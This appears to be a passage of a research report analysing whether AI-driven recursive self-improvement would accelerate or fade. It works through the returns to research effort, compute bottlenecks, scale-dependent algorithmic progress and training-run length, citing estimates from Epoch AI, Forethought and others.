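It is tempting to multiply these savings together. Using 7.1 for size, 5.17 for weight decay and averaging, and 3.5 for synthetic text gives

7.1 × 5.17 × 3.5 ≈ 130

The calculation includes the effect of model size twice, because the 5.17 figure already assumes infinitely large models. The three numbers are also measured against different baselines. The gain from size is relative to a compute-optimal model trained on its data once, and the gain from synthetic text is relative to a model trained on the same text 20 times. A method that greatly improves a badly tuned model may do little for a well-tuned one.

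Xu and colleagues found a clear case of two techniques providing mostly the same benefit. Earlier studies had reported that when data is scarce, models that learn by filling in randomly hidden words do better than ordinary language models. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues got the same result, a loss of 3.60 for the word-filling model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.48. Hiding words and strong weight decay had both mainly been preventing memorisation.

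Some gains add up. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and also trained an ordinary model on text with some words hidden. The model improved a little more, about as much as it would have with 1.3 times the data. With only 100 million tokens, the extra gain was equivalent to 1.06 times the data. Researchers therefore have to test methods in combination, and nobody seems to have tested all of these together.

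Even the inflated product of 130 would only shrink a 50,000-fold gap to almost 400-fold. But if the fair ratio is only 100, the low end of the estimates that include what a child sees and hears, a few more improvements of this size could close most of the gap.

### Paying for data with compute

Most of these methods use more compute to save data. The five models that Kim and colleagues averaged were probably each trained on the text 16 times, judging by the team's rule for choosing settings. That takes 5 × 16 = 80 times as much compute as training one such model on the text once. Running five models also takes five times as much compute as running one, although this is partly avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on text generated by averaging eight models, it kept 83% of the improvement.

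Training on text with hidden words means processing each batch twice. Yang and colleagues gave all their models the same number of training tokens, but that count leaves out the compute used to find related documents, train the model that writes the synthetic text, and generate that text. EfficientZero V2 has to simulate many possible futures for every real move.

Using more compute to reduce the data needed is often worthwhile for companies. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. In fields such as medicine or robotics, where a single example may be expensive, an extra thousand passes through the data could be cheap by comparison.

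Trading compute for data is less attractive in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays roughly fixed. The extra compute would have to come from the same chips that run the AI researchers and their experiments. A method that saves both compute and data would help most, and a few exist. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a model first on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns generated by a simple program, then on real text. The model learned the real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text. Presumably the patterns taught it to work out hidden rules, which is also useful for language. But a factor of 1.5 is small, and researchers will probably find the easiest improvements first.

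### Whether leading models have become better learners

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and thinks companies have mainly added more and better data. As evidence, Patel cites an estimate that openly available models are only four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but those answers don't reveal secret training methods. If such methods were behind most of the progress, catching up should be harder.

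This is indirect evidence at best, because competitors can also catch up by discovering the same methods or hiring people who know them. A direct test would train one model with an old method and another with a new method on the same data, then compare the results. Companies don't publish such tests for their leading models, and they usually don't reveal how much data they used.

Estimates of training efficiency can't substitute for estimates of sample efficiency, because training efficiency can improve while sample efficiency gets worse. Chinchilla is an example. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and performed clearly better, but it had a quarter of the parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. By the usual measure, this was a large algorithmic improvement, even though it came from using almost five times as much data.

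Some evidence suggests that researchers haven't tried very hard to save data. The usual setting for weight decay comes from a 2020 paper, and as late as 2025 Kim and colleagues halved the data a small model needed, mostly by increasing weight decay. While new text was plentiful, companies had little reason to look for such savings. That is now changing. In NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that started in 2026, everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, and the lowest loss wins. If the contest continues for a few years, it will show how quickly sample efficiency can improve when people work on it directly, though only for small models.

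Models have become better at learning from the prompt, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. But more practice at learning new things during training can make a model quicker at learning a new game, so this improvement is compatible with Patel's view that training itself is about as inefficient as before.

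## Working out whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

In recursive self-improvement, each advance in AI also provides more or better researchers to look for the next one. Economists have a standard equation for working out whether this can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, applied it to software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Chan and colleagues also apply it to a future in which AI does all AI research.

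### The equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is software quality. *A* doubles if developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute, or run twice as many copies of it on the same chips. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. *E* is research labour, meaning the number of researchers, adjusted for how fast and how well they work.

The exponent λ describes what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they get in one another's way, for example by unknowingly running the same experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

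growth rate = *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

With β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve, so human teams can keep the growth rate constant only by hiring more researchers.

Under full automation, better software supplies the extra researchers. If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. The growth rate becomes

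growth rate = *c* × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

*r* = λ/β > 1

The ratio *r* is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research labour. Under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles research labour. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, quality grows at a steady percentage rate. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

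### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup> ≈ 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training.

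The first nine doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or about 17 months in total. The growth rate rises tenfold after log<sub>2</sub>(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, so after nine, software is improving more than ten times as fast as today. A year of progress at the current pace would then take about five weeks.

Progress is this fast only at the end. All nine doublings take just under a year and a half in the example, compared with about 40 months at today's pace. But the example starts at today's pace, and switching on millions of AI researchers could make progress jump immediately, which would shorten even the first doubling.

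### Two ways for slow learning to matter

If AI systems learned so slowly that every step took 50% longer than in the example, the 17 months would become about 26. Each doubling would still take 76% as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate.

Suppose instead that slow learning makes extra researchers less useful. For example, thousands of AI researchers might need the same scarce data, so doubling their number would mostly leave more of them waiting for it. If this halves λ to 0.70, *r* falls to about 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 24% longer than the last, and progress fades.

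| | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| Every step 50% longer | 6.8 months | 2.3 months | 0.8 months | 26 months |
| λ halved | 4.5 months | 11 months | 25 months | 9 years |

Much of the dispute about learning speed is over whether slow learning is a constant obstacle or one that grows as AI improves. AI systems need far more data than people do, but this gap doesn't settle the question. Software quality doubles every few months even though today's models learn inefficiently, so the 4.5-month doubling time already reflects that inefficiency. The gap would lower *r* only if it became a bigger obstacle as AI improved, for example because each new generation needed much more real-world data than the last and that data arrived at a fixed rate.

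A constant delay can still matter in practice if it is long enough. If every step took ten times as long, the 17 months would become 14 years. Progress would still accelerate, but the early years would not look like an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of *r*

The values of λ and β in the example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year in three areas of AI, as a stand-in for research labour, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast software had improved. The table adds two other estimates, one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) and one from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

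| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. (The ranges for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals.) In the other areas, the data are compatible with either accelerating or fading progress.

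The individual exponents are less reliable than their ratio. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. They hope the data can determine *r* even though it can't determine λ and β separately. But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β must be about 0.72, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months instead of 17.

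Another way of measuring research effort gives a lower result. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year (2.3 times) and its spending on compute at 1.3 (3.7 times), while training became more efficient at a rate of 1.1 (3 times). They give compute a weight of about 0.67, its share of research spending. Dividing the growth in output by the weighted growth in inputs gives

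1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below 1. If compute is a separate input and the number of chips stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill would also divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1.

### Before AI can do all the research

So far, *r* has described a world in which AI already does all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback could sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. They break the loop into links and measure the strength of each one by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

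(software efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capabilities) × (capabilities gained from software efficiency) > 1

They use 1 for the first link, since both research effort and software efficiency have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last link, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. At this value, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain an acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

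Cunningham and colleagues estimate the middle link from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff's answers were too high.

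But the threshold is uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, the first link becomes ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The gain per point has probably also been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

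Even a strong self-improvement loop may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

They also model a case like the one discussed at the July 2025 workshop, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Such a system might still discover a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm, which could broaden its progress to other kinds of work.

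### More capable or cheaper to run

The basic equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Each has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion.

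If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much research gets done. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and its labour is unlimited. If tasks can't replace one another at all, total research rises at most tenfold, because people can give the remaining tenth ten times as much attention. If the elasticity is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold.

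If AI improves only in capability, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to run all of it. The AI workforce doesn't grow, and ideas still get harder to find.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. After removing the part of the growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

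Both results are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure depends on which input ranges Tadepalli considered plausible, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the combinations, which is a more robust finding.

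The argument about learning bears on the capability returns, which would be lower if AI needed a lot of data to learn each new kind of research task. Their central estimate could fall by more than two thirds before dropping below 1. The estimate for efficiency returns could fall only slightly before dropping below 1, but those returns depend on how much compute a finished model needs to run, not on how much data it took to train. The data on efficiency are also especially poor. One of Tadepalli's sources puts efficiency growth at about 9% a year and another at more than threefold a year. Among the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, while 85% did among the fifth with the fastest.

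### The time between rounds

In all these equations AI improves continuously, but real AI systems improve in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one round of the improvement loop the generation time. It can be months or more if each round needs a new training run, or seconds if an AI only rewrites the software around it.

A continuous model with *r* above 1 predicts infinite software quality by a certain date. In Chan and colleagues' example, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months. Ord shows that this can't happen if each generation takes some minimum time, because only a finite number of generations then fit into 19 months, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity, the generations would have to shorten quickly enough. For example, if they took a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so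 on, infinitely many would fit into two years.

A fixed generation time changes the example a lot. Suppose each round takes three months, and the AI researchers get better only at the end of it. Software quality rises by about 40% in the first round, and the gains grow each round until the tenth multiplies quality by five. Progress still accelerates, but the equivalent of nine doublings takes 30 months instead of 17, and software quality never becomes infinite.

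If each round multiplies quality by the same amount, there is no acceleration once the rounds have stopped getting shorter. Ord considers this fairly plausible and describes what it would look like. Progress speeds up while AI takes over from people and the rounds shorten, then continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1.)

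Learning that is slow in calendar time therefore works differently from the two cases in the table. It can set a minimum for how long a round takes without necessarily lowering the returns to research. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far developers could lower that minimum by training more efficiently or improving a model between full runs.

None of this makes self-improvement slow enough to be safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

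### Doubts about the inputs

One uncertainty is what *A* should measure. Existing estimates of *r* use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI copies that can do research depends on the compute needed to run each one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research reduces both at similar rates. The ability of each copy may also matter more than the number of copies. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. If a small gain in ability is worth more than a large gain in numbers, the true *r* could be higher than the estimates.

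Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure can even become infinite without an extraordinary advance. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks is infinite, but it may still be bad at everything else.

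The figures for research labour are also flawed, because counting papers on language models leaves out useful work from neighbouring areas. For instance, today's language models rely on residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which came largely from research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research outside AI companies has grown more slowly than research inside them. If so, counting the outside research would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, which biases the estimate of *r* upwards, because some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that compute.

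Extrapolation is the hardest problem to fix with better data. Economists have tested the equation on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times within months. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish.

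*r* will also change over time, and it must eventually fall below 1 because software can't improve forever on the same chips. So even if we knew today's *r* precisely, we wouldn't know how long an acceleration would last. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that test the assumptions directly, for example by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and measuring how much progress each group makes.

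### How large the speed-up might be

Davidson and Houlden took these uncertainties into account when forecasting what would happen once AI can fully automate AI research. They varied the immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of what software can do, and the value of *r*. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

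That leaves about a 40% chance that the speed-up peaks at between three and ten years of progress in one year, and another 40% chance that it never reaches three. These are years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, which came from both more compute and better software. To compress three of them into one, software would have to improve more than three times as fast as it has recently, because it would also have to make up for the contribution of new chips.

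Davidson and Houlden call these numbers guesses. Most ranges for *r* include values both above and below 1, so nobody can calculate the probability from the historical data alone. The best reading of their forecast is that a large speed-up is more likely than not after full automation, while a decade of progress in a year is possible but unlikely.

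## Judging the limits set by hardware, experiments and training time

This report has so far treated research labour as the only input to progress, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers can't learn which ideas work without compute, and that chips are of no use unless someone has useful experiments to run on them. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers but leave the number of chips roughly unchanged, so a lot depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

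### How far labour can replace chips

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants the most research for its money will then use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which it raises that ratio. The usual formula assumes that σ is always the same:

*F* = (*wK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *w*)*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

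Here *F* is the pace of research, *K* is compute, *E* is research labour and *w* is the weight of compute. We measure *F*, *K* and *E* relative to today, so each starts at 1.

If *K* stays at 1 and σ is below 1, the pace has a cap however much labour grows. Then ρ is negative, so as labour grows without limit, *E*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and the pace approaches *w*<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights (*w* = ½) and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the cap is 2, so even infinitely many researchers would only double the pace. If σ is about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the cap is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. There is no cap if σ is 1 or higher. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>*w*</sup>*E*<sup>1−*w*</sup>, which with equal weights is the square root of labour.

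| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |

The elasticity hardly matters with ten times the labour, but with a million times the labour it makes the difference between doubling the pace and multiplying it by a thousand. This is a problem for forecasters because any evidence from today's companies comes from the smaller increases in labour, on the left side of the table.

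The cap also depends on the weights. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, lowers the cap at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6.

### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

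In the first version of the estimate, the two inputs are labour and raw compute, and σ is 2.58. When the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee, so they spent a larger share of their money on it. Companies behave this way when they can easily replace one input with the other.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives an elasticity of σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

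The estimates differ because each operation became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of nearly that size rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless shifted their spending towards compute. They were taking advantage of lower prices if they were buying operations, but paying more for something they couldn't do without if they were buying large experiments.

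How much a fixed supply of chips slows progress depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Suppose AI researchers double the efficiency of software while the number of chips stays fixed. If a test only has to involve a model of a given capability, each test now takes half as much compute, and the company can run twice as many. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. Since experiments and research labor have both doubled, neither holds the other back, and the elasticity of substitution between them stops mattering. But if a useful test always takes, say, 1% of the compute in the largest run, greater efficiency doesn't allow more tests. The largest run produces a better model with the same number of operations, so each test takes as much compute as before.

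Whitfill and Wu also work out the conditions for an explosion at each value of the elasticity, σ, if better software adds researchers but not experiments. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour has to be above 1. With a weight of a third, for example, *r* has to be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill would divide their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

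That last result is about acceleration that never ends. A 32-fold cap on the speed of progress would still allow a year of progress in about 11 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. An elasticity slightly below 1 could therefore end an intelligence explosion without preventing it from starting.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu know of one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate depends mostly on how staff numbers changed. The first version relies less on that assumption. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Because 27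 observations with this much guesswork can't support either number, I would treat the two estimates as showing how much depends on which version is right.

### Davidson's case against a low cap

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, critics of the explosion argument borrowed an elasticity of about 0.7 from US manufacturing, which would cap the pace of progress at five or six times today's. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries imply caps of about 2 to 100 times today's pace, and Davidson thinks most of these caps are too low for AI research.

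Some of the objections are about measurement. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also study what happens when a factory gets more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one, and their median answer was six times.

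The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This seems right for plans and code, but testing whether the new way of working is better would still require experiments.

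Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, not compute as such, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Davidson also argues that experiments don't have to be near the size of the largest models to be useful. Over the past ten years, the world has been able to run fewer experiments of that size, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

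I don't think this settles the matter. A shortage of experiments appears only when there are enough researchers to run them all, and skilled researchers were also scarce for most of that decade. With millions of AI researchers, experiments could become the scarce input for the first time.

Finally, Davidson finds the low caps hard to believe, because an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones early, choose better ideas and optimise every piece of code. He considers a cap below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, but admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap. The company researchers whom Forethought interviewed in 2025 give the sceptic some support. They expected 900 times as much labour to make progress 2 to 20 times faster. With equal weights, that corresponds to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93, so their answers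 range from a tight limit to a very loose one.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then have little effect early in an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion, in which software raises the effective amount of training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that pace, the same improvement would take more than six years.

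### Algorithms that only help large models

Past progress in algorithms might have depended on the growth of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made the training of language models more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

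They took a small modern language model, undid known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Here too, the combined saving was smaller than the product of the individual savings, a factor of 7.9 rather than 21.7.

The rest of the explanation lies in improvements that get better as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes using two designs, the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which was standard before 2017. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

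| Source of the gain | Training efficiency gained by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla law) | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| Together | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. Both gains depend on size, and at a small compute budget of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all the progress in algorithms may total only a 20-fold gain. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (chips doubling in performance every two years) would bring in a decade.

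Measured progress can therefore continue even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a company trains a model of the same modern design every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time. Its training becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to the LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as that of an ordinary Transformer.

If the number of chips stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too, and estimates of *r* based on them would be too high. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this into their forecasts by assuming that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecasts can't count as evidence against one.

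The size of the correction depends on how people measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. For an explosion with fixed chips, we should instead test the new methods at the old budget of 10<sup>25</sup>. Suppose the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match that smaller model. The gain is then 2.5 times. In terms of growth rates, the correction is

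ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76

Davidson considers this kind of effect small. But reducing *r* by a quarter would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 1.4, which is still above the threshold, and would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, which is just below it. The distortion is also larger when researchers compare models many years apart, because compute has grown more in between. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, and they probably already have the data to do so.

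Gundlach and colleagues' largest scaling runs used models with only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor a lot. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

They also conclude that if the best ideas look unimpressive in small models, researchers may overlook them unless they can afford large tests. That would support the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using only very small models, by comparing results across several sizes, though they already knew which design to test. A large AI workforce could apply the same method to thousands of unproven ideas, but it would have to trust the trend before anyone had trained a large model.

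### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the loss of the company's models had fallen over time. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the best available at the time, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the models used. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification cited by LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

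A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, so the run would use less than 0.2% of it.

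This weakens the idea that ever larger training runs explain most of the recent progress. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company uses compute for much more than the final training run. It can use a great deal of compute on experiments to find a method that needs little compute in the final run.

Anthropic's total compute supply was certainly growing while it made these discoveries. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, and outsiders don't know how much went into experiments. Anthropic has shown that algorithms can improve quickly without enormous training runs. But its disclosure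 doesn't show whether they would have improved as quickly with the chips it had in 2023, which is the question that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

### How long a training run has to take

Even with enough chips, training takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an intelligence explosion.

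Companies choose that length, though. A longer run gives a model more training, but the company has to settle on a method at the start and misses any improvements that researchers find in the meantime. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and software efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*. For a model due on a certain date, a run of length *d* gives effective training in proportion to

*d* × e<sup>−*gd*</sup>

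which is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, *g* is about 0.154 a month and the best length is 6.5 months. If progress becomes ten times faster, the best length falls to 20 days. Acceleration would therefore push companies towards shorter runs. Each run would get only a tenth as much training, but at the new pace better software would make up for that in about six weeks.

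Epoch AI uses a similar trade-off, which includes growing budgets and better hardware, to estimate the longest useful training run. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless companies add chips faster.

Companies can also shorten the wait by updating models between full runs or by training more efficiently. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system whose discoveries have already cut a language model's training time by 1%. But if a model needs a full new run to become more capable, neither method removes the wait.

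Some steps also have to happen one after another, however many researchers or chips there are. In training, each adjustment of the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. More chips can process more examples per adjustment, but beyond some point this no longer reduces the number of adjustments needed.

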